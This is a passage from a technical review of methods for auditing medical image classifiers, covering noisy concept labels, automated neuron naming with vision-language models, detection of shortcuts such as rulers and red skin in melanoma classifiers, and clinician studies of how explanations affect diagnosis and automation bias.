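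In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) trained such models on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as "grey back", and on photographs of 50 kinds of animal, with 85 concepts. They flipped each concept label in the training data with a fixed probability. The bird model's accuracy at identifying species was 74.3% with correct labels, 50.4% with 20% of the labels flipped, and 4.0% with 40% flipped. Its concept accuracy fell much less, from 96.5% to 91.6% and then 85.4%.

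The loss of accuracy was concentrated in the roughly 23% of concepts that lost more than average, which Park and colleagues call "susceptible". With 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was 66% for the susceptible concepts and stayed at 99% for the rest. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most influence on the prediction were all susceptible.

They suspect that the susceptible concepts are ambiguous, and also point out that flipping labels obscures rare concepts. The arithmetic supports the second idea. Flipping 20% of labels gives a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 each, so for a concept in 5% of images, only 17% of the positive labels would be right. A dermatologist would most want an audit to find rare but telling signs, so this pattern is worrying for automated labels in medicine, even though the only evidence for it here comes from birds.

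The experiments on animal images also showed that a correct final answer is weak evidence that the model got the concepts right. Park and colleagues compared training the two halves of the model separately with training them together.

| Training | Animal identified, correct labels | Animal identified, 40% flipped | Concept accuracy, correct labels | Concept accuracy, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
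| separately | 86.5% | 41.9% | 78.5% | 75.3% |
| together | 88.8% | 81.7% | 77.8% | 57.4% |

The jointly trained model still identified most animals correctly when its concept predictions were not much better than chance. It was evidently passing information about the animal through concepts that no longer meant what their names suggested. In medicine, a model like this would give good diagnoses with wrong reasons, and measuring its accuracy would not reveal the problem.

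Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, tested a more realistic pattern of errors on the same bird photographs. They used the original annotators' confidence ratings, which ran from 1 to 4, and flipped 10% of the labels with the highest rating, 20% of the next, and so on up to 40% of the lowest. A standard jointly trained model then identified the species correctly in 73.3% of photographs, down from 75.3%. The AUC of its concept predictions fell further, from 0.94 to 0.88. This fits the result for the jointly trained animal model, whose final answers also declined less than its concept predictions.

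They also proposed a training method that is less sensitive to wrong labels. During training, the model draws a label at random according to its current prediction and learns from the given label only when the two differ. On average, this multiplies each correction by the probability that the model assigns to the opposite label. A wrong label to which the model assigns a 50% probability therefore has half its usual effect, but one assigned only 10% keeps 90% of its effect. With the errors based on confidence, the method raised species accuracy to 79.3% and the concept AUC to 0.91. Because it works only during training, it doesn't help an auditor who is counting labels.

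For an audit, the most useful result may be that expert corrections help more when they target the concepts about which the model is least certain. Park and colleagues simulated an expert who corrects some of the model's concept predictions for each bird. After training with 20% of labels flipped, correcting ten randomly chosen concepts raised species accuracy from 50.3% to 62.1%, while correcting the ten least certain concepts raised it to 82.0%. When 40% of training labels were flipped, accuracy reached only 53.1% even with every concept corrected, because the step from concepts to species had also been trained on bad labels.

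An auditor could also send the dermatologist the photographs with borderline scores first. This finds many errors with little review, but it doesn't replace the weighted sample, because it misses wrong labels with confident scores. Errors linked to the outcome also need their own check. Park and colleagues tested a version in which concept labels were wrong only where the species label was also wrong, and reported that uncertainty still identified the susceptible concepts. They describe this link as relatively simple compared with those real data may contain.

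### Labels from a general vision-language model

In the bird and animal experiments, the researchers chose which labels would be wrong. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses labels from GPT-4.1, a general model that accepts images, and nobody knows in advance how many are wrong. Its method, M-CBM, turns an existing classifier into a concept bottleneck model. The researchers tested it on three datasets. The only medical one was the set of dermoscopy photographs from the 2018 skin-lesion competition, which covers seven diagnoses.

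M-CBM first uses a sparse autoencoder to split the classifier's activity into features. For each feature, GPT-4.1 receives ten images that activate it, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't, and proposes a concept name. It then labels up to about 1,000 images per concept as showing the concept or not. It receives these images in grids of 25, along with a reference grid of the 25 images that most activate the feature. Labelling cost about $0.14 per concept, or roughly $10 for the 73 skin concepts.

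When about five concepts on average explained 95% of each decision, the resulting skin model had a balanced accuracy (the average over the seven diagnoses) of 70.1%, compared with 75.4% for the original classifier. Its concept predictions had an AUC of 0.81, but De Santis and colleagues measured this against labels that GPT-4.1 had also written, because no expert labels existed for these concepts. They say that a high score shows only that the concepts are consistent and learnable. If GPT-4.1 labelled every reflection a white streak, the model could learn to do the same and score perfectly.

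The only evidence on label accuracy comes from photographs of birds. De Santis and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's labels with human labels on 25 photographs for each of 293 bird concepts.

| What GPT-4.1 saw | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| the concept's name and a grid of 25 photographs | 65.9% |
| the same, plus 25 reference examples | 69.5% |
| reference examples and one photograph at a time | 74.0% |

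These figures understate the accuracy somewhat, because each human label came from a single non-expert, and many are wrong. Still, plain names of bird parts are probably easier for a general model than terms like "irregular globules". Labeling one photograph at a time was clearly better but needed 25 times as many requests, which is impractical for a million images but practical for the 2,000 photographs of an audit.

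De Santis and colleagues also tested whether wrong reference images would cause GPT-4.1 to mislabel photographs. They replaced five of the 25 examples with photographs of another concept, then added another photograph of that concept to the grid to be labelled. GPT-4.1 wrongly marked 23.2% of these added photographs as showing the original concept, compared with 19.8% of ordinary photographs without it. The difference was not statistically significant, and they conclude that the model relies on the concept's name. But there were only 293 added photographs, so the result is compatible with an increase of up to about 8 percentage points. The second concept was also chosen at random. A harder test would use reference images for "blue-white veil" in which a ruler appears most of the time.

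On the skin images, replacing GPT-4.1 with an open-source labelling model, InternVL3.5, reduced the number of concepts from 73 to 38, because the names were more generic and more of them merged. Accuracy with about five concepts per decision fell from 72.8% to 67.3%. Two auditors using different labelling models on the same classifier could therefore report quite different lists of concepts.

Another of their experiments shows how much a concept label can reveal about an image's class when the labelling process has access to that class. VLG-CBM, an earlier method, assigns each concept to certain classes and looks for it only in images of those classes. De Santis and colleagues replaced its bird concepts with random phrases such as "bird pizza". The model still identified species about as well as an ordinary classifier, and needed only one or two "concepts" per decision. A phrase that a labelling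 model can attach only to albatrosses is a code for "albatross", regardless of its meaning. When they labelled the concepts on all images regardless of class, accuracy dropped sharply with both random phrases and real concepts.

This is an extreme case of noise linked to the outcome. The same thing would happen on a smaller scale in the invented audit if someone saved time by searching for streaks only in photographs the classifier had called malignant. For the same reason, the prompt shouldn't mention the diagnosis or the melanoma score.

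### Wrong masks in a medical test

The closest medical experiment on wrong masks concerns a vision-language model that answers questions about images. Huang and colleagues built a test of 2,494 multiple-choice questions on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, endoscopy images of polyps, and kidney CT scans. A segmenter marks a region, and the model sees the image with the mask drawn on it. Their system, TUNE, also chooses what to segment and how to draw the mask, then compares the model's answers with and without the mask and keeps one.

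They tested the same trained model with the segmenter's masks and with random wrong ones. For 1,564 questions whose masks had a matching reference, they also grouped the results by Dice score. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Masks | Questions | No mask | Mask drawn on the image | Full TUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from the segmenter | 2,494 | 68.2 | 70.2 | 76.5 |
| random wrong masks | 2,494 | 68.2 | 64.2 | 68.6 |
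| Dice of at least 0.9 | 887 | 75.6 | 79.3 | 82.3 |
| Dice between 0.7 and 0.9 | 428 | 75.2 | 77.8 | 81.5 |
| Dice below 0.7 | 249 | 65.1 | 60.2 | 71.5 |

Good masks helped a little, but when the Dice score was below 0.7, the model did about 5 points worse than it would have without a mask. The model was already weakest on these questions, so the segmenter failed where help was most needed. Because the system compared answers at the end, it did no worse than the model alone, even with random masks.

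Correct masks sometimes made answers worse. On the chest X-rays, a less specialised version of the model changed 8.1% of its answers from wrong to right when given the reference mask, and 5.7% from right to wrong. Some of these changes are chance, because picking between two answers produced without any mask also corrected 3.8% and made 3.3% wrong. Accuracy also depended on how the mask was drawn. For GPT-5.6, replacing a coloured overlay with calliper marks raised accuracy on the chest X-rays by 14.7 points and lowered it on the polyps by 6.0.

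None of this measures neuron names, and the Dice of 0.7 is not a safe threshold for them, since the name in the pigment-network example was already wrong with masks that had a Dice of 0.75. The lesson about the segmenter does transfer. According to TUNE's instructions to its own model, BiomedParse, as used there, almost never returns an empty mask and maps an unfamiliar phrase to the nearest term it knows, often a whole organ. An auditor who took every mask from such a segmenter as evidence that the concept is present would have a specificity close to zero.

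### How many neuron names the errors could change

Once the auditor knows the error rates, they can test the neurons' names by adding more errors of the same kind. If the segmenter misses 20% of photographs with streaks and falsely marks 10% of the others, the auditor deletes another 20% of the streak masks at random, copies false masks into another 10% of the unmarked photographs, and names all 512 neurons again. The auditor does this for every concept, repeats the process 20 times, and counts how often each neuron kept its name. A name that changes when these errors are added may well have resulted from the segmenter's original errors.

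The error rates are estimates, so some of the repeats should use the highest rate in each interval. If specificity differs between photographs called malignant and those called harmless, the added errors should differ in the same way.

Adding false masks at random underestimates the harm from a segmenter that always makes the same mistake. For the concepts that matter most to the conclusions, the auditor should therefore also add false masks where the sample showed them to occur, for example on reflections. Suppose 300 of the 512 neurons have names after the first round, and 250 of them keep their names in at least 19 of the 20 repeats. The auditor then either sends the other 50 to the dermatologist, along with the undecided neurons from the overlap method, or reports them as unnamed.

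## Looking for shortcuts with automated labels

Suppose neuron 212 of the invented classifier keeps the name "ruler" in the noise test. The auditor still doesn't know whether rulers affect the melanoma score. The auditor can't tell from the classifier's accuracy either, because the doctors who took the training photographs also took the hospital's test photographs and put rulers beside the same kinds of moles. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes the general problem that test images often contain the same misleading associations as the training images, so average accuracy stays high.

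To check whether the neurons' names point to real shortcuts, the auditor ranks the neurons by their effect on the diagnosis, sorts the names into clinical signs and possible shortcuts, and looks at the images. The auditor then alters the images or the network and measures how the score changes.

### Ranking the neurons and sorting their names

In many networks, the last steps are simple enough that an auditor can calculate each neuron's effect directly. The network averages each activation map, multiplies the average by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Suppose the invented classifier works this way. Neuron 212 has a weight of 1.5, and its average activation is 0.8 in photographs with a ruler and 0.1 in the others. It adds 1.2 to the total in the first group and 0.15 in the second. With the usual logistic conversion, the 1.05 difference would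 raise a melanoma score of 0.30 to 0.55.

An average over all photographs can hide such a neuron. If a fifth of the photographs have a ruler, neuron 212 adds 0.36 on average. A neuron that adds 0.5 to every photograph would rank above it, even though it doesn't help tell one mole from another. It is better to rank neurons by their largest effects.

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, used automated labels to look for shortcuts in a melanoma classifier with 512 neurons in its next-to-last layer. They traced the output score back through the network with concept relevance propagation, which assigns each neuron a share of the score, and recorded each neuron's highest share across the test images.

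To name the neurons, they took the 20 test images that activated each one most, cropped them to the relevant part, and averaged their vectors from WhyLesion-CLIP. They then measured how well the average vector θ_k of neuron *k* fitted a group of phrases C:

a_k = max over c in C of [s(c, θ_k) − s(empty, θ_k)]

Here s is cosine similarity and "empty" is a prompt with no concept. A positive value means at least one phrase fits the neuron better than the empty prompt does. Dreyer and colleagues calculated the value once for valid concepts and once for suspected shortcuts. In their scheme, a neuron that fits neither group needs a closer look.

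The valid concepts for melanoma followed the ABCDE rule, which doctors use to check a mole's asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution. The phrases included "ragged border", "blue-white veil" and "larger than 6mm". They also included "changing" and "growing", although a single photograph can't show either. The list of suspected shortcuts had 23 phrases, based on artefacts reported in earlier studies. Five described a ruler or scale, and others described plasters, hair, ink and red skin.

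The classifier had neurons for blue-white veil and irregular streaks, as a dermatologist would hope. But neuron 403 matched "measurement scale bar", neuron 508 matched a blue plaster and neuron 272 matched red skin. The scale-bar neuron contributed slightly more to "melanoma" than to "other", much like the invented neuron 212. The red-skin and plaster neurons contributed strongly to "other".

Anyone can recognize "ruler" as a shortcut, but "red skin" is harder to judge because redness around a mole can accompany either a melanoma or a harmless growth. A dermatologist should decide whether such labels count as shortcuts before seeing which neurons matter most to the classifier.

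The auditor then looks at the images, which for neuron 212 should include photographs with moderate activation as well as those with the highest. Photographs of harmless moles with a ruler are especially informative. If they activate the neuron as strongly as photographs of melanomas with a ruler do, the neuron is probably responding to the ruler rather than the mole.

### Changing the image or the network

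To test the suspicion about rulers, the auditor of the invented classifier takes 200 photographs of harmless moles with no ruler in them and pastes a ruler into a copy of each. Any foreign object might change the score, so as a control the auditor pastes a plain strip of the same size and colour into a second copy. The auditor runs every version through the classifier, then runs them all again with neuron 212 switched off. The table gives invented results.

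| Version of the photograph | Mean melanoma score | Mean score, neuron 212 off |
|---|---|---|
| original | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| with a plain strip | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| with a ruler | 0.34 | 0.28 |

The ruler raises the score by 0.13 more than the strip does, so the classifier relies on rulers. With neuron 212 off, the ruler still adds 0.08, so other neurons account for more than half of the effect. An auditor who had only switched off the neuron on the original photographs would have seen a change of 0.01 and might have dropped the suspicion.

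An edit like this also exposes a false shortcut caused by labelling errors, because it compares the same mole with and without the ruler. The pasting itself is simple. If D is the original photograph, A is a photograph with a ruler, and M is a mask with values from 0 to 1, the new image is

D′ = D · (1 − M) + A · M

Dreyer and colleagues used this formula to paste rulers and plasters from real test images into clean ones. Removing a ruler is harder, because software has to generate the skin underneath. A text-prompted segmenter can mask the area to erase, but if it misses some of the markings, the ruler may still have some effect.

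To simulate red skin, Dreyer and colleagues blended a uniform pink into the whole image at 30%. They compared two ways of repairing the classifier. The first was to switch off 40 neurons whose names indicated artefacts. The second was to remove training images with artefacts and retrain the network on images with artefacts pasted in at random. Both improved accuracy on clean images, raising it from 71.4% to 72.8% for melanomas. Retraining strongly reduced the network's sensitivity to the artefacts. Switching off the neurons reduced it only slightly, and the pink tint then still lowered accuracy on the other lesions by more than 20%.

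So the artefacts also acted through neurons other than the 40 named ones. Some of these may have had clinical names, since the list of valid concepts included phrases such as "red and blue color".

The direction of the tint's effect is also puzzling. The red-skin neuron contributed to "other", so a pink tint should have pushed non-melanomas further towards "other", but the classifier misclassified more of them. The tint covers the mole as well as the skin and reduces the contrast of the whole image by 30%, so it may also have changed clinical signs. The test is good evidence that the classifier is sensitive to colour, but weaker evidence that the red-skin neuron causes this sensitivity.

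Editing one feature at a time can miss a joint effect. In a classifier of everyday objects, Dreyer and colleagues found that the output for "ox" depended partly on palm trees, carts and Indian people. They generated pictures with these features but no ox. When each picture had only one of the features, the "ox" output still separated the generated pictures almost perfectly from real pictures of oxen, with an AUC above 0.98. When the pictures had all three, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the top five predictions for more than half of them. For the invented classifier, the auditor should therefore also paste in a ruler and an ink mark together.

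### Starting from the classifier's mistakes

An auditor can also find a shortcut without naming any neurons, by using automated labels to describe the images that a classifier gets wrong. The best-known example in dermatology is MONET, an image–text model published in 2024 and trained on 105,550 skin images and their captions. *Toward trustworthy medical AI via leveraging foundation models* describes using MONET's labels to audit both datasets and classifiers.

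MONET's scores had a mean AUC of 0.766 against the SkinCon dermatologists' labels on 1,645 clinical photographs, across the 21 concepts with at least 30 examples. On average, a photograph with a concept scored higher for that concept than one without it about 77% of the time.

| Labelling model | Mean AUC | Concepts with an AUC above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| MONET | 0.766 | 19 of 21 |
| CLIP | 0.692 | 9 of 21 |
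| network trained on the dermatologists' labels | 0.692 | 11 of 21 |

AlphaNeural's *MONET (Medical cONcept rETriever)*, a copy of the model card, makes the more modest claim that MONET is competitive with models trained on expert labels. The comparison also used ordinary photographs. For dermoscopy, the evidence is that two dermatologists looked at the images that MONET scored highest for a concept such as redness and confirmed that they showed it. This check gives little indication of how many images with redness MONET missed. For artefacts such as purple ink and orange stickers, the developers showed the highest-scoring images but gave no error rates.

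To audit a dataset, MONET's developers average the image vectors of the malignant and the benign images, subtract one average from the other, and measure how well each phrase fits the difference. On about 71,000 dermoscopy images, "orange sticker" was the phrase most strongly associated with benign lesions. Dermatologists had used the stickers mostly on children, who rarely have skin cancer. Redness was associated with malignant lesions in the images from a Barcelona hospital, but with benign ones in those from Vienna.

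A classifier trained on images from one city should then make predictable mistakes on images from the other. The developers trained a network on the Vienna images, and its AUC fell from 0.885 on other Vienna images to 0.707 on those from Barcelona. They grouped similar-looking test images and compared each low-accuracy group with the most similar high-accuracy group. In one low-accuracy group, which MONET described with words such as "erythema" and "salmon", the network classified 55 of 74 malignant lesions as benign. The network trained on Barcelona images made the opposite mistake, classifying 103 of 197 benign lesions as malignant in its worst group, which MONET described with words such as "pinkish" and "red".

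This fits the reversed association well, but it doesn't show that redness caused the errors. The hospitals probably also differ in their cameras and patients, so changing the colour of the images would be a more direct test. The method also needs images in which the shortcut fails. An auditor with only Vienna images would have seen few such errors, because redness was a useful clue there.

Radiologists have seen the same pattern with chest drains. According to *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a network detected a collapsed lung with an AUC of 0.940 in X-rays with a drain and 0.770 in those without. This comparison needs only a label for drains, which a segmenter or image–text model could supply. It doesn't prove that the network relies on the drain, since patients who need one may have larger collapses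 that are easier to see. Erasing the drain from the image would distinguish between the two explanations.

*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) looks beyond the shortcut feature to the part of the network that responds to it. It studies chest X-ray classifiers that may rely on text stamped on the image, such as a hospital code, instead of the lungs. It looks for the responsible attention heads, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different areas of an image, and reports a causal check of what they do. The paper goes beyond heatmaps because a developer has to know where in the network a shortcut is to repair it.

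Image–text models for such audits now exist outside dermatology. HKUST (2026) describes one trained on 23 million image–text pairs from scientific articles. The tests cover 10 types of medical imaging, including pathology slides, and one of the tasks is concept labelling.

### Asking dermatologists to describe the differences

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues started without a vocabulary of concepts. They trained image generators to alter a photograph until a classifier changed its prediction. For each photograph, the generators produced a pair of "counterfactual" images, one classified as benign and the other as malignant. The training penalised changes that didn't affect the prediction, so any visible difference within a pair should be something the classifier uses.

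The audit covered five dermatology classifiers, two of them from smartphone apps. Two dermatologists independently reviewed pairs of images in random order, without knowing which image the classifier had called malignant. They first chose the image that looked more like a melanoma, then described every difference they noticed in their own words.

For all five classifiers, the most common difference was darker pigmentation of the mole, which dermatologists also treat as a warning sign. Three classifiers also used an atypical pigment network in dermoscopy images. But the dermatologists also recorded many differences in the surrounding skin, such as hair, brown spots and a pinker tone. For one classifier, 42% of the dermoscopy pairs differed in pinkness in the same direction.

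DeGrave and colleagues then confirmed the effect of colour directly by shifting the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopy images and rerunning the classifiers. Making the images pinker lowered DeepDerm's malignancy score by as much as 0.17 and raised Scanoma's. The direction of both changes matched the dermatologists' descriptions. This result is stronger than MONET's finding on redness, because only the colour of each image changed. They could not test most of the other differences this way, because no reliable method existed for adding, say, a pigment network without altering anything else.

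This audit required much more work from experts than the others did. They examined thousands of images, and at one minute per pair, 2,000 pairs would take each dermatologist about 33 hours. But the experts weren't limited to a list of concepts. For example, two of the classifiers tended to rate skin with prominent grooves as more benign, and SemanticLens had no phrase for skin grooves.

The generators have blind spots too. DeGrave and colleagues point out that their analysis reveals little about features that are rare in the images, such as patches. SemanticLens did find a neuron for plasters, because someone had put "band-aid" on the list. The generators can also change several things at once. When the skin around a mole was darkened, the dermatologists couldn't tell whether the classifier was responding to skin tone or lighting.

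### Shortcuts that nobody listed

Critics can object that an audit based on labels finds only the shortcuts its vocabulary covers. SemanticLens found rulers, plasters and red skin, but all three were on its list of suspected shortcuts. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) raises a similar concern about explanations in general.

Using a language model to look for shortcuts still relies on prior knowledge if the prompt describes the shortcut. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses an AI auditor to judge the features of a sparse autoencoder for chest X-rays. For each feature, the auditor sees the five training images that activate it most, with the active areas highlighted. The prompt includes a warning that every patient with a collapsed lung in the training data also has a chest drain, so the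 classifier can detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. It also lists other suspicious features, such as the patient's position and external hardware. An auditor with these instructions may be good at recognising drains, but that wouldn't show that it could discover a shortcut nobody had described to it.

The best reply to the objection is to review the unnamed neurons. In the "ox" audit, some influential neurons matched the listed phrases no better than they matched an empty prompt. Dreyer and colleagues looked at the images and found that these neurons responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which often appeared with oxen in the training data. They could then add these terms to the vocabulary. For the invented classifier, the auditor can start with the 50 unnamed neurons that have the largest effects on the melanoma score. Showing the images to someone who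 hasn't seen the vocabulary also helps.

This review works less well if each neuron plays only a small part. In one network, the most influential neuron accounted for up to 60.8% of the score for "ox", while in another, a VGG-16, no neuron accounted for more than 8.0%. Many neurons in the VGG-16 also responded to several unrelated things. The melanoma classifier was a VGG-16 too, which may be one reason switching off 40 of its neurons achieved so little.

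Some shortcuts are also invisible to people. Achara, Puvol-Antón and Hammers (2025) note in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* that networks can predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray or brain MRI even where people can't see the difference. No one would recognise such a feature in a neuron's top images. Their method calculates correlations from heatmaps to locate the areas linked to an attribute such as sex, so nobody has to identify the feature by eye. An auditor can also compare each neuron's activation with the patient's sex and age, the hospital and the camera. These labels come from the records, so they don't require a segmenter or a dermatologist.

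### Testing the audit with planted shortcuts

A published audit lists the shortcuts it found, but the number it missed is unknown. Researchers can measure how often an audit misses shortcuts by training classifiers on images with deliberately added shortcuts and checking whether the audit finds them.

MONET's developers did this with five concepts: crust, hyperpigmentation, plaque, erythema and papule. For each test, they trained a network on 500 malignant images that all showed the concept and 500 benign images that didn't. They then reversed the association in the test images. The mean AUC fell from 0.779 to 0.458, which is worse than guessing, so the networks had learned the shortcut. The developers repeated this 20 times per concept and counted how often the planted concept appeared at the top of the list for any low-accuracy group of images.

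This definition of success is generous because each test had about 20 such groups and a hit in any one was enough. The last column below is a rough calculation of how often random lists would succeed, assuming 20 independent groups and terms chosen from SkinCon's 48.

| Planted concept is in the | MONET | CLIP | Random lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| top 1 | 59% | 27% | 34% |
| top 2 | 80% | 52% | 57% |
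| top 3 | 89% | 66% | 72% |

MONET's 89% was only 17 percentage points above the 72% expected by chance, and CLIP did no better than chance. The top-1 figure of 59% is probably the fairest guide, but even that came from an easy test, because every malignant training image had the shortcut and the vocabulary included the correct term. An audit would probably find the invented ruler less often, because it is a much less reliable clue to the diagnosis.

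Other tests vary the strength of the shortcut. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) describes training classifiers on three sets of images, each with a different correlation between a feature and the diagnosis. An image generator then adds or removes the feature, and the change in the classifier's confidence measures how much the classifier relies on that feature. If the method works, the change should grow with the correlation.

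*Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) built a shortcut into a smile detector by combining it with a detector of arched eyebrows. It then edited a photograph of a face to change the "smiling" output and measured how much the output of a separate eyebrow detector changed. The relative change was 0.97 for the combined classifier and 0.01 for the original. The difference is very clear, but it comes from one example and is not a detection rate.

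The original smile detector served as a control, which a test with a planted shortcut needs. In the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues, the heatmaps would have scored perfectly if the researchers had tested only the networks that relied on the watermark.

For the invented audit, a colleague could train 20 small classifiers, ten with a planted shortcut and ten without, and not tell the auditor which are which. Some of the shortcuts should be as weak as the ruler, and some should be missing from the vocabulary. The shortcuts should also differ in kind. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* cites work by Boland and colleagues in which a network's early layers picked up noise spread over the whole image, while its later layers picked up a red square. An audit that names only the neurons in the last layer may be better at finding the square than the noise.

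If the auditor found eight of the ten planted shortcuts and raised no false alarms, the 95% interval for the detection rate would run from 44% to 97%, and the false-alarm rate could be as high as 31%. Testing more classifiers would narrow these ranges without taking more of the dermatologist's time, as long as the planted features are ones anyone can recognise, such as stickers and coloured squares.

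## What clinicians do with right and wrong labels

A test with planted shortcuts measures how often an audit finds them, but in a real audit a person still has to judge whether the neurons' names are right. That person is often a clinician on a review panel, who looks at the names and example images before a hospital uses the classifier. A treating doctor instead sees the result for one patient, perhaps with a list of the signs that led to it, and has to make a diagnosis.

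Almost all the experiments concern doctors who treat patients. They measure whether an explanation improves the diagnosis, whereas a panel reviewer has to find mistakes in the explanation.

### How clinicians rate concept explanations

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical image models. Heatmaps and similar methods appeared in 37 studies, and concept-based explanations in only six. The median study had ten clinicians. The reviewers rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias, partly because they gave that rating to every study with fewer than ten clinicians.

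The largest of the six concept studies involved 46 clinicians at six hospitals, who looked at ultrasound scans of fetal growth. They judged explanations based on anatomical landmarks and image quality useful in 75% of cases. The review reports 72.4% for explanations that outlined structures. Neither figure shows whether the clinicians would have noticed a wrong label, since an explanation can seem useful and still be wrong. Experts also probably agree more about fetal landmarks than about streaks or irregular globules.

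Studies of prostate MRI allow a rare comparison of explanation types within one specialty. In one study, ten radiologists rated heatmap-style explanations poorly for trust, clarity and clinical use, mainly because the highlighted areas were inaccurate. A companion study of ten participants found that such explanations didn't help radiologists detect lesions. In a third study, seven radiologists used interactive explanations based on concepts, and their understanding, trust and scoring accuracy improved. Ud Din and colleagues conclude that the type of explanation matters at least as much as having one. The evidence is thin because the groups were tiny and the systems differed in other ways, so the interaction may have helped as much as the concepts did.

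Favourable ratings are weak evidence. In one of the better studies in the review, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood a model's output. A panel member who tells an auditor that a label is clear may therefore have misread it.

### Named signs in melanoma diagnosis

The review omits two larger studies of concept explanations in dermatology, possibly because its search required a term for surveys or questionnaires. Both tested a system that looks for named signs in a dermoscopy image, such as black dots at the edge of a mole, then shows the doctor a written list of the signs and outlines each one in the image.

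In the earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) had 116 clinicians diagnose melanomas and harmless moles in three phases. The clinicians worked alone in the first phase, saw the system's diagnosis in the second, and saw the diagnosis and the signs in the third.

| Measure | Alone | With the diagnosis | With the diagnosis and signs |
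|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the system | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The system's diagnosis improved the clinicians' accuracy. Adding the signs made no significant further difference to accuracy, but it raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the system by about 18%.

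The 4.8 percentage point increase in agreement with wrong diagnoses was not statistically significant (95% interval −1.2 to 10.9). Even so, the clinicians were poor at telling right advice from wrong. The system's balanced accuracy was 81% on its test images. If it was right equally often in the reader study, the clinicians followed right diagnoses about 82% of the time and wrong ones 68% of the time.

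Clinicians who regularly took part in scientific discussions about dermoscopy gained more from the signs. Those who rarely used dermoscopy did best with the diagnosis alone, and their accuracy fell most when the signs appeared. Experience seemed to help clinicians use the signs, which is a reason to choose experienced dermatologists for a panel, but the correlation between experience and benefit was only 0.2.

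The later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), did find a gain in accuracy. In it, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the system's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with the signs as well. Of these dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. They saw the same images in both phases, always with the signs in the second, so part of the gain could come from seeing the images again.

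The researchers also tracked the dermatologists' eye movements and found that the dermatologists looked at more points when they disagreed with the system. If panel reviewers behave the same way, they will give the least scrutiny to a name that matches their expectations.

### When the advice or the explanation is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. An explanation could reduce it by exposing a mistake, or increase it by making the mistake sound reasonable.

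In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested both possibilities with 85 doctors and medical students. Each participant judged 80 chest X-rays. The classifier suggested one finding per X-ray, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. It gave no explanation for 20 of the X-rays, a heatmap for 20, a short written explanation for 20, and both for 20. Three radiologists had rated each explanation's factual correctness on a seven-point scale, and the researchers split the explanations at the midpoint of the ratings.

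| Suggested finding | Less correct explanation | More correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| wrong | "revealing" | "misleading" |
| right | "confusing" | "convincing" |

Over all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly among the four conditions, but differences appeared when the researchers looked at right and wrong suggestions separately. When the suggestion was wrong, participants who saw only text were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those who saw text and a heatmap, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only a heatmap. In the "misleading" cases, text made participants 10.1 points more likely to agree with the wrong finding than no explanation did.

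Text had the opposite effect in the "confusing" cases, where the classifier's finding was right but its explanation contained errors. Participants were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with a heatmap, apparently because they accepted the finding despite the errors. This trust helps a treating doctor whenever the classifier is right, but a panel reviewer with the same trust would miss the faulty explanation.

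Combining text and heatmaps worked best when the quality of the explanation matched the correctness of the suggestion, with accuracy 7.1 points higher than with text alone and 4.5 points higher than with a heatmap alone. Participants still liked text best. They also thought the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the model with text, although both used the same classifier. Certainty, measured as how often participants chose "definitely present" over "maybe present", didn't differ significantly between the types of explanation. It was highest when a correct suggestion came with a good explanation.

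One weakness is that the right and wrong explanations accompanied different X-rays. The statistical analysis allowed for some images being harder than others, but the researchers did not show the same X-ray and suggestion to some participants with a right explanation and to others with a wrong one.

Only six of the review's 51 studies explicitly measured whether explanations made clinicians safer when a model was wrong. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. The mixed study is the most relevant to concept labels. Its six participants saw scores for named attributes together with typical examples, and their confidence rose for both right and wrong predictions. In a study of 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, more detailed explanations lowered accuracy.

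Ud Din and colleagues also describe a larger experiment that they left out of their main analysis because its explanations were made by hand. It covered 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists reading mammograms. Heatmaps, with or without numerical attributes, did not reduce the radiologists' reliance on wrong suggestions.

### An accidental test of a bad concept label

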